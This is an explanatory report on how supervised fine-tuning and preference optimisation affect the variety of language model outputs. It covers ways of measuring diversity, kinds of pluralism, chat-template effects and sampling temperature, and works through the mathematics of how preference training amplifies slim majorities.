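# Does Training Language Models to Follow Users or Majorities Preserve Diversity, or Only Reproduce Dominant Patterns?

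## What following means and how variety in answers is measured

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, each with its own probability. Together, the probabilities of all possible answers form the model's output distribution for that prompt. Nobody sees this distribution directly, but someone can estimate it by sending the same prompt a few hundred times and counting how often each kind of answer appears. If the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time", many answers will compare time to a river, some to a thief and perhaps one to a glacier.

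Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT in two phases. They train a base model to predict text, then put it through post-training, a series of shorter training stages that teach it to answer questions and carry out instructions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, start from the observation that post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models do, even though users want different things and the base model's training text contains nearly every view that anyone has written down. This report calls any such loss of variety "narrowing". Many researchers call all of it "mode collapse", though that phrase best fits the extreme case in which one or a few answers take nearly all the probability. People disagree about how far narrowing goes and whether it matters, partly because they use "following" and "diversity" to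 mean several different things.

### From base model to assistant

Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled web text, academic papers and similar material, then on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. For the larger of the two models, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The phases overlap a little because the developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in late base training.

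Post-training then has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on pairs of prompts and example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the learning rule as next-token prediction, so SFT applies the same rule as base training to a much smaller and more uniform body of text. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, all written by two other AI models.

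The next step, preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use those judgements to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which is the version at the start of this step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the pairs. Developers trained the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model on about 200,000 such pairs. The raters can be language models instead of people, and another language model judged some of the pairs for the chat version of Olmo 3.

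The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as sums or code. A fixed rule replaces the reward model.

### Following the user and following the majority

These steps give the model a following tendency, which combines two dispositions that can lead to different answers, one to do as asked and the other to produce what people approve of.

One meaning of following is doing what the user asked for in this conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, tells them to honour user requests unless these conflict with a higher-authority instruction. It also lists maximising users' autonomy within the bounds of safety as a general aim.

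The other is following the majority, which means producing what most of the examples contain or most of the raters prefer. The training procedure causes this without any explicit rule. SFT raises the probability of whatever the example answers have in common. A reward model gives each answer one score, however much the raters disagreed about it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that RLHF in effect fits the model to an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise.

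Following the user and following the majority usually look the same, because raters tend to prefer answers that do what the prompt asks for. The difference shows when the prompt leaves a choice open. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the example of a request for a recipe. The assistant may follow the majority and suggest a dish with animal products, because most people eat them, but it should follow the user and switch once it learns that the user is vegan.

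### Why following might keep variety

One argument is that because users differ, a model that follows them will give varied answers without being trained for diversity. Many queries leave room for this variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. It classified 26,070 of them, about 70%, as allowing many good answers, and only 8,817 as having a single right one. People's opinions often vary too. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) finds that in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs in a collection of international survey questions, no answer was chosen by more than 60% of respondents.

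A default answer is what a model gives when the prompt does not specify a view or style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends defaults as overridable starting points, a "best guess" when the user has stated no preference. It says they preserve steerability, which is how well a model adopts another view or style when told to. If that is right, a user can get an unusual answer by adding one sentence to the prompt.

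The other argument starts from imitation and has some mathematical support. Training to predict text penalizes the model at each step by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70% of writers finish a certain sentence one way and 30% finish it another way. A model that assigns these endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 averages a penalty of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 averages 0.93. A model that gives the majority's ending a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty the first time the other ending appears. The best imitator therefore reproduces rare endings at their true rate. Sorensen and colleagues rely on this property when they suggest training on more data from a population to represent it better.

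This second argument is the stronger one, I would say, were it not for a condition that is easy to miss.

Imitation preserves whatever variety the examples have. A base model imitates the writing of millions of people, while a model in SFT may be imitating two other models. Preference optimisation does not preserve even that much variety, because it rewards high scores, and a model can get the highest score every time by repeating the same answer.

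### What requests leave out

The argument from users also has a gap, because it requires the differences between people to show up in their prompts, and mostly they don't. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which annotators with a complete instruction in front of them managed to convey all of it through a chat window 34% of the time.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as a travel adviser that should mention visas, left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost without fail. They did much better on format (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), which is roughly what we would expect if post-training has built in what most people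 want most of the time. The results also changed with the model version. Between two releases of GPT-4o a few months apart, answers to the same prompts became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

When a user leaves out details, a system's wrong guesses about them can be hard to notice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, systems that search for sources and write a report, on queries with details removed. The reports covered less of what the user needed, but their citations were as accurate as before. Removing the user's preferences did less damage than removing the question's scope or technical terms.

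Models also have default answers where no majority preference justifies them. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave a model puzzles with several equally valid solutions, 32 times each, and took the most frequent valid solution as the default. On one set of puzzles with six solutions, the default made up 58–72% of the valid answers. If the model had chosen evenly among the solutions, the most frequent one would have made up about 26%. On political questions, the default may itself be neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that GPT had a majority response on 84 of 107 neutrally worded Swedish issues, and that this response was neutral or ambivalent on 77 of those 84.

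Two users who want opposite things but type the same prompt draw from the same output distribution. A model that follows instructions can tailor its answers to them only if at least one of them says more about what they want and the model is still steerable. Dierking and colleagues stress that a strong default and weak steerability are separate properties, although one-sided training produced both in their experiments.

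### Where the variety is

Most experiments measure variety across repeated answers to one prompt. Variety across prompts is different, because a model might give each question a different answer but write them all in the same format and tone. Variety across models determines whether a dissatisfied user gains anything by switching. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gathered answers from 105 models to a prompt for any word at all, and 372 of the 816 answers were "serendipity".

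Variety within each model and variety across models are separate quantities, and one can be high while the other is zero. Suppose one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief. Neither model varies its answers, but the two models differ from each other. If both models instead used each metaphor half the time, each would vary and the difference between them would disappear, yet the pooled answers would look the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, distinguish these cases with three scales borrowed from ecology, which separately measure variety within the average model, differences among models and variety in the whole pool.

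Variety can also be measured in users' finished work, the point furthest from the model, after they have picked, edited or thrown away what it gave them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

### Three ways to represent many views

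When people disagree, the aim is usually to represent their disagreement, not to produce variety for its own sake. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with an invented case in which a city asks whether it should expand its car-free streets. In this case, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are.

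Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does, so if half the population favours broad expansion, half of the model's answers do too. This suits simulated surveys, but someone has to specify the population, which is awkward for a product with users everywhere. The model also reproduces harmful opinions as often as the population expresses them.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response sets out all the reasonable positions, here all three. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public regards as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and a poor decision can give a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one.

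A model is steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully take up any perspective it is told to, for instance by arguing the case of residents with limited mobility. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can lead to stereotypes, and that someone must still choose which perspectives to allow.

Following the user well is close to steerable pluralism, and imitating a population accurately gives distributional pluralism. Neither guarantees a response that covers the whole range of answers. RLHF might encourage such responses if raters like them, and *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-training does move models in that direction, by combining what used to be several separate answers into one longer answer. A model can also have one kind of pluralism and lack another. For example, an assistant that always recommends exemptions unless told otherwise fails the distributional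 test badly but may be perfectly steerable.

Matching the overall shares doesn't show that a model represents each group accurately. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### Measuring it

The simplest measure asks how often two independent answers to the same prompt would be identical. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a match is the sum of their squares, and one divided by that sum is the effective number of answers:

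effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With N equally likely answers, the effective number is exactly N. With a 70/30 split, the squared shares are 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58, so the effective number is 1/0.58, or 1.72. With a 95/5 split, the sum is 0.905 and the effective number is 1.10. The model still gives the less common answer 5% of the time, but by this measure it behaves almost as if it had only one answer.

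Ecologists have long used the same formula to count species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places it in a family called the Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, whose members differ in how much weight they give to rare species. The choice matters for minority answers, meaning acceptable answers that few people in the relevant population would give or prefer:

| Split | Answers present | Entropy-based number | Effective number (squares) | 1 / largest share |
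|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70/30 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 | 1.43 |
| 95/5 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 100/0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of distinct answers doesn't change until the minority answer disappears. The formula with squares changes little at that last step, falling from 1.10 to 1.00. The two measures can differ widely. In the one-word test, the models produced 122 different words, but the formula with squares gives an effective number of about 4.5.

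Few real answers are single words, and two essays almost never match exactly, so researchers measure how similar answers are instead of counting identical ones. A common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of a set of answers is one measure of their variety. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) belongs to a line of work that extends the effective number to account for similarity, so that ten paraphrases of one idea count as little more than one answer.

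Embedding distance can make answers with different ideas look alike, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, length and tone whatever they contain. Jiang and colleagues treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign that answers were converging, and used answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.1, for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction.

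Word-level measures count distinct words and short phrases. They take little compute, but they can mislead because stories can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in content. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that one post-trained Olmo model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for its base model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

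People, or another language model, can also judge whether two answers differ in a way that matters. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures with human judgements in a small study, with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of answers. Embedding distance had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with the human judgements and word overlap roughly 0.65, while model judges told what kind of difference to look for reached 0.9 or more. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), using a much larger set of outputs, found only moderate agreement among the three types of measure, with word overlap and model judges agreeing least. A reported percentage fall in variety is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

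Even a good measure of variety needs a human baseline, because people repeat each other too. People also say that time is a river, and they would very often give the same answer if asked to complete "as busy as a". Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such a baseline but gave up on the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model.

### When variety is wanted

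In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) judges variety in answers by the task. Any variety in replies to "What is the capital of France?" is error, because the question has one answer. A request for a poem has no single right answer, so a model that keeps returning the same poem has failed.

Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types by the kind of difference between answers that a user would care about. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, all of which can be checked. A mathematics problem should get the same answer every time, though a second method of solving it may be welcome. A request for advice calls for different points of view. A single prompt can need both consistency and variety. Dhingra argues that a model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should be consistent about dosages and drug interactions but vary the treatments it suggests.

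*Beyond One Output* (2026) interviewed people who write prompts for a living or for research and found that they made the same distinction between facts and creative work. This distinction complicates every comparison between a base model and its post-trained successor, because a base model's variety includes wrong, irrelevant and nonsensical answers. A drop in the effective number of answers doesn't show whether post-training removed those or a good answer that few people would have given.

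## Learning by imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as base training, known as cross-entropy, and adds it up over the tokens of the example answer:

loss = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example, and q is the probability the model gave each token, given everything before it. The prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all the examples.

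As the example of the 70/30 sentence ending showed, the best imitator gives every answer at its true rate, rare ones included. The general reason is that when people answer a prompt in proportions p, the average loss has two parts:

average loss = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The entropy depends only on how varied people's answers are, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the divergence. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) starts from this equivalence. In the sentence example, the model with a 95/5 split has a divergence of 0.32, and only a 70/30 split would bring it to zero.

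### What a limited number of examples does

Real training stops short of that optimum. Skobelev and colleagues worked out what happens to variety along the way. They take the probability that two independent answers match, which is the sum of squares behind the effective number of answers, and divide the model's value C(q) by the population's value C(p):

R = C(q) / C(p)

At R = 1, the model's answers are as varied as those of the population it imitates. At R = 2, the model has half as many effective answers as the population, and below 1 its answers are more varied than the population's.

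If someone repeated the fine-tuning many times on fresh samples, the average ratio would be

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

Variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ from run to run. Suppose the population splits 50/50, half of the runs produce a 70/30 model and the other half a 30/70 model. The runs are right on average, but two answers from the same model match with probability 0.58 instead of 0.50, so R is 1.16. Random error makes a model more repetitive whichever answer becomes more likely. Squared bias measures the error that all the runs share, and it too can only raise R.

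The alignment term is positive when the shared error favours already common answers and negative when it favours rare ones. If the population splits 70/30 and every run produces a 50/50 split, squared bias adds 0.08, alignment subtracts 0.16, and R drops to 0.86. Imitation can therefore either narrow or widen the model's range of answers, although two of the three terms can only narrow it.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

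|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The matching probability concerns pairs of answers, and the KL divergence for a pair is twice that for a single answer. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ at a given KL divergence, therefore limits the gap between the model's and the population's matching probabilities to the square root of the single-answer KL divergence. For a model that splits 95/5 when the population splits 70/30, the gap is 0.325 and the limit is 0.57. The KL divergence is also how far the loss is above its minimum, so a model that gets close enough to the minimum must have nearly the right amount of variety.

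The limit is of little use for long answers because divergence adds up over tokens. Once the total passes 1, the formula only rules out gaps larger than 1, which are impossible anyway. R also measures only the amount of variety, so a model that answers 30/70 where the population answers 70/30 has an R of exactly 1.

The first of three experiments used artificial languages in which the true probability of every next token is known. For each language, Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample size and too narrow at most of the others. In the second language, the models started with a strong preference for 32 common tokens, and their average R was about 4.5 with 500 training sequences. Most of the narrowing came from variance and squared bias rather than from that starting preference.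 The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it accounted for at most 31% of the excess.

### Imitating a population

The second experiment fine-tuned four small assistant models on three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), both from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS), from which the experiment took 22 countries. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question with lettered options. The experimenters read the model's probability for each letter directly, so sampling played no part. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were much narrower than the respondents, most of all on the WVS. These are the median values of R before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the available answers:

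| Model | GSS before | GSS after | WVS before | WVS after | ANES before | ANES after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.77 | 1.01 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 1.01 | 2.92 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

About 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median R within 10% of 1. Training on fewer could do harm. Qwen3.5-2B started with about the right variety on the GSS, but early fine-tuning raised its R to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. Training also moved the models towards the right answers, with the typical share of probability on the wrong options falling from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%. The median R was still between 1.01 and 1.08 when measured against respondents whose answers were not used in training.

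The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest problems and the solutions people submitted. The researchers compared the programs' structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs varied more than the human-written ones (R of 0.74 and 0.84), and the two Gemma models' programs varied less (1.04 and 1.64). After fine-tuning, R was between 0.92 and 1.00 for all four models. This evidence is weaker than the survey evidence because the comparison leaves out programs that Python cannot parse, and before fine-tuning Python could parse only 13.5% of one model's programs.

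Matching a population this way requires example answers sampled from it. The survey models had such answers, including about 12,500 per question from the GSS alone, so the training data contained people's disagreement. The fine-tuned models were also tested on the same questions they were trained on, with only the respondents changed.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found a less encouraging result using the same World Values Survey, with 15 questions for training and six others for testing. After SFT on the survey answers, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model matched individual respondents 52.9% of the time, up from 38.4%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 73% to 68% of the human standard deviation.

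The unfamiliar questions may explain part of the difference, but the method of choosing answers also matters. Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so even a model that imitated people perfectly would give the same reply for everyone with the same description. Ziaei calculated that the best possible single guesses would keep only about 31% of the human spread. Ordinary sampling barely helped on the two models Ziaei tried it with (50% became 51%, and 62% became 65%), but both had been trained with DPO, which has a different objective from SFT. SFT can reproduce how a population divides on a question when it has enough of that population's answers to it, but neither experiment shows that this carries over to new questions.

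### One answer per prompt

Unlike a survey, which collects many people's answers to each question, a typical instruction data set has a single answer to a prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time". The loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Any remaining variety has to come from similar prompts with different answers, or from what the model retains of its base training.

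Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame the loss of variety on two failures that follow from this. The model neglects patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets alternatives it learned in base training. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with one demonstration each, and scored the overlap in words and phrases among a model's answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100. A language model graded the quality of the answers from 0 to 5.

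Three of the six models were pure base models, so they give the cleanest comparison. After SFT, their overlap roughly doubled on story prompts (from 11.4 to 22.5 for Mistral-12B) and rose three- to fourfold on short instructions. Quality also improved, from 3.9 to 4.8 for Mistral's stories, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. Qwen-3-8B was the only exception among the six, with stories that overlapped slightly less after SFT. Its starting point was unusual because it had already been through post-training and tended to reason aloud before SFT instead of telling the story.

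Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the two explanations by changing the loss. One version, which gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens, cut the overlap in Mistral's stories from 22.5 to 16.8. Another, which limits forgetting, cut it to 14.3. Both changes helped, which is decent evidence that both failures occur, but neither brought the overlap down to the base model's 11.4. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) describe a similar concentration on particular response patterns and worry mainly that it leaves too little for later reinforcement learning to explore.

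An obvious remedy is to give each prompt several answers, but the effect depends heavily on where those answers come from. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a language model reword the original answer several times and then discards any version whose meaning has changed. A model that imitates this data perfectly will vary its phrasing but keep giving the same answer. This suits the method's purpose of detecting made-up facts, but it does not help the model produce minority answers.

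### One or two teachers

Developers often train a language model, the student, on example answers from another model, the teacher. If the teacher gives one solution 95% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly will too, and more examples from the same teacher only make the copy more exact. Karouzos and colleagues report that in the Olmo 3 models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from two teachers coincided with a 62% loss of variety in meaning, compared with a 38% loss when the data was broader.

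Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, varied how many teacher models wrote the example solutions while keeping the number of solutions fixed. In one comparison, every puzzle came with twelve solutions, either all from one teacher or one from each of twelve. After the same reinforcement learning, the student model trained on twelve teachers' solutions solved more new puzzles in at least one of several attempts than the student trained on one teacher's. For a larger student, going from one teacher to twelve added about 18 percentage points to the share of puzzles solved within 64 attempts, while going from 16 kinds of training puzzle to 399 added at most 6.4.

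Using twelve teachers may help simply because one of them is better. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write all the candidate solutions, then chose either a varied or a similar set from them. Training on the varied set still gave higher scores, by 3.4 to 6.2 points on average across ten mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem. Variety in the examples is therefore what matters, and the number of teachers is a rough proxy for it. The scores measure problems solved after a further stage of training, so they are only indirect evidence of how varied the student's answers are.

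### The chat template

Software wraps the user's words in a chat template before the assistant receives them. The template is a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These markers appear in SFT examples but almost never in ordinary web text, so they are a reliable cue for answering in the style of the examples.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing the template cue. They gave five assistant models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions, and compared the variety of the answers on nine tasks, from explaining how muscles grow to inventing a news item. The bare instructions produced more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average embedding distance between completions of the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. On the same task, it rose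 from 0.39 to 0.56 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which has had no preference optimisation, so the effect does not depend on preference training.

The conversational layout mattered more than the particular markers. When the researchers replaced the markers with meaningless symbols in the same layout, variety recovered only a little. With plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, variety was still well below its level with the bare instruction. The uncertainty in the model's next token was also lower with the template from early in the answer, when the topic is still open.

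Other experiments had similar results. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of fourteen models. With the template, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

The template reduces variety, but a good part of the narrowing after SFT is there with or without it. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions with no template, and report that its answers were as varied as those of a template-trained model given bare instructions. Their results support this for factual questions, but much less for stories. On one story task, the model trained without a template scored 0.40 for variety, hardly above the 0.36 that the template-trained model scored with its template. Without its template, the template-trained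 model reached 0.47. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that assistant models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when both got a plain text-completion prompt, and that the template typically reduced variety further.

Leaving out the template also has drawbacks. In the small Llama model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24%, and compliance with explicit formatting instructions fell by almost half. When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to general requests, the templated answers did better at every number of samples, despite being less varied. A bare instruction looks more like base training text, and it brings back some of the base model's unreliability as well as its variety.

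### What a perfect imitator would still leave out

Even if a model reproduced every answer at exactly its true rate, most users would never see the rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 independent draws (0.99 to the power of 20). It takes 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and a typical user reads one answer. Proportional reproduction keeps minority answers in the output distribution, which is useful for simulating a survey but does little for a user who needs one of those answers.

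Products usually don't sample in proportion to the model's probabilities. Most have a setting called temperature, t, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16, and an answer that had a 1% chance against a single rival appears about once in 10,000 draws. At t = 0 the model always gives the majority's answer. Real answers contain many tokens and the adjustment applies to each one, so the effect on whole answers is harder to work out, but lower temperatures favour the common choice at each step.

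Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much of the variety in training text models reproduce. They gave models from three open families short openings from their training data, had them generate a few more tokens, and compared the results with the original continuations. Diversity was measured as the effective number of distinct continuations, adjusted for similarity. It was 8–12% lower than in the training text with plain sampling, and 31–35% lower when the model always took the most probable token. For these models and these very short texts, imitation itself reduced diversity a little, and the choice of sampling rule could reduce it far more.

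Raising the temperature above 1 makes minority answers more likely, but it does the same for tokens that make no sense. At t = 2, a 70/30 split becomes 60/40, which gives the minority a larger share than it has in the population. But a model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that make no sense. If two good continuations have 69% and 30%, and 1,000 bad ones share the last 1% equally, then at t = 2 the bad ones together take about 70% of the probability. Verine and colleagues show that, in general, raising the temperature may at first increase the share of good answers that a model covers, but beyond some point reduces it, because only a few tokens make sense in most positions.

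Cutting off improbable tokens before sampling doesn't solve this, because some valid tokens rank below invalid ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models concentrated probability on a few valid continuations, followed by a long tail that mixed valid and invalid ones. Any cut-off therefore either excluded valid answers or let invalid ones in.

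Sampling at a high temperature can produce more correct answers, but they may be very similar. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) raised the temperature in steps from 0.6 to 3.0 on a set of programming problems. The share of problems with at least one correct program among the samples peaked at 91% at a temperature of 2.6, then dropped steeply. At that peak, the correct programs had a structural distance of 0.175 from one another, compared with 0.264 for the same model after fine-tuning meant to broaden its answers, and no temperature closed the gap.

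## How preference training turns a small lead into near-certainty

If 55% of a population gives one answer and 45% another, a model that imitates the population perfectly gives each answer in the same proportion. Suppose instead that a model starts out giving both answers equally often and is trained with preference optimisation, and that 55% of raters prefer the first answer. With the settings developers usually choose, the model that best meets the training objective gives the first answer at least 88% of the time, and sometimes practically always. This follows from the arithmetic of the objective, so it can happen even when the raters are unbiased and the training works correctly.

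### From comparisons to scores

In RLHF, the answers that raters compare usually come from the reference model itself, and the reward model turns the raters' choices into a score r(y) for each answer y. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

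Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the best fit is a gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An 80/20 split produces a score gap of 1.39, a 55/45 split produces a gap of 0.20, and a 50/50 split produces no gap. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. At this point, anyone who knows that the gap is 0.20 can still calculate that the split was 55/45, but can't tell who the 45% are.

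### The best possible model

Developers then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The average is over answers the model itself writes. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and a larger β strengthens that penalty.

Exactly one distribution maximises this quantity:

optimal probability of y = (reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

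Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any model q, the objective equals

β × (ln Z − KL(q ‖ optimum))

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when q equals the optimum. Like SFT, preference optimisation therefore trains the model to match a target distribution, but the target is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the rewards.

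DPO has the same optimum but no separate reward model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses DPO to train models to write consensus statements, identifies the key step as inverting the formula, so that it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β × ln(model probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

When we subtract one answer's reward from another's, the Z terms cancel. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each rater's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which developers can fit directly to the comparisons.

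### From 55% to 88%

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put these steps together for a population that disagrees. With two answers, dividing one optimal probability by the other removes Z:

P(A) / P(B) = (ref(A) / ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the exponential is simply the raters' odds, p / (1 − p), raised to the power 1/β. Put another way, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it, to the power 1/β:

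P(A) ∝ ref(A) × p^(1/β)

According to Slocum and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100.

Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B equally often. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds in their preferences are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises these odds to the power of 10, which makes them about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. If 55% prefer A, odds of 1.22 to 1 become 7.4 to 1, and the model gives A 88% of the time. With the same 55% split, the odds at β = 0.01 are about 500 million to one. The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1.

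| Raters preferring A | Reference model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 50% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 55% | 10% | 12% | 45% | over 99.9999% |
| 55% | 90% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9999% |

The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is small even for a model that drops an answer entirely. In the 55/45 case with an even reference model and β = 0.1, suppose B has a reward of 0 and A has a reward of 0.20. A model that stays at 50/50 incurs no penalty and scores 0.100. A model that copies the raters' 55/45 split scores 0.110 after the penalty. The score peaks at 0.144 for the 88/12 model. Even a model that always gives A scores 0.131, well above the model that copies the raters' split.

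Preference training can amplify a majority more when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Their generalised formula assumes that one score per answer explains all the raters' choices. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each option equal probability, the trained model gives the leading option a probability of 99.996%, compared with 88% when the same 55% share faces a single rival. Even without a majority, an option with 30% support ends up with about 75% when the others have 25%, 25% and 20%.

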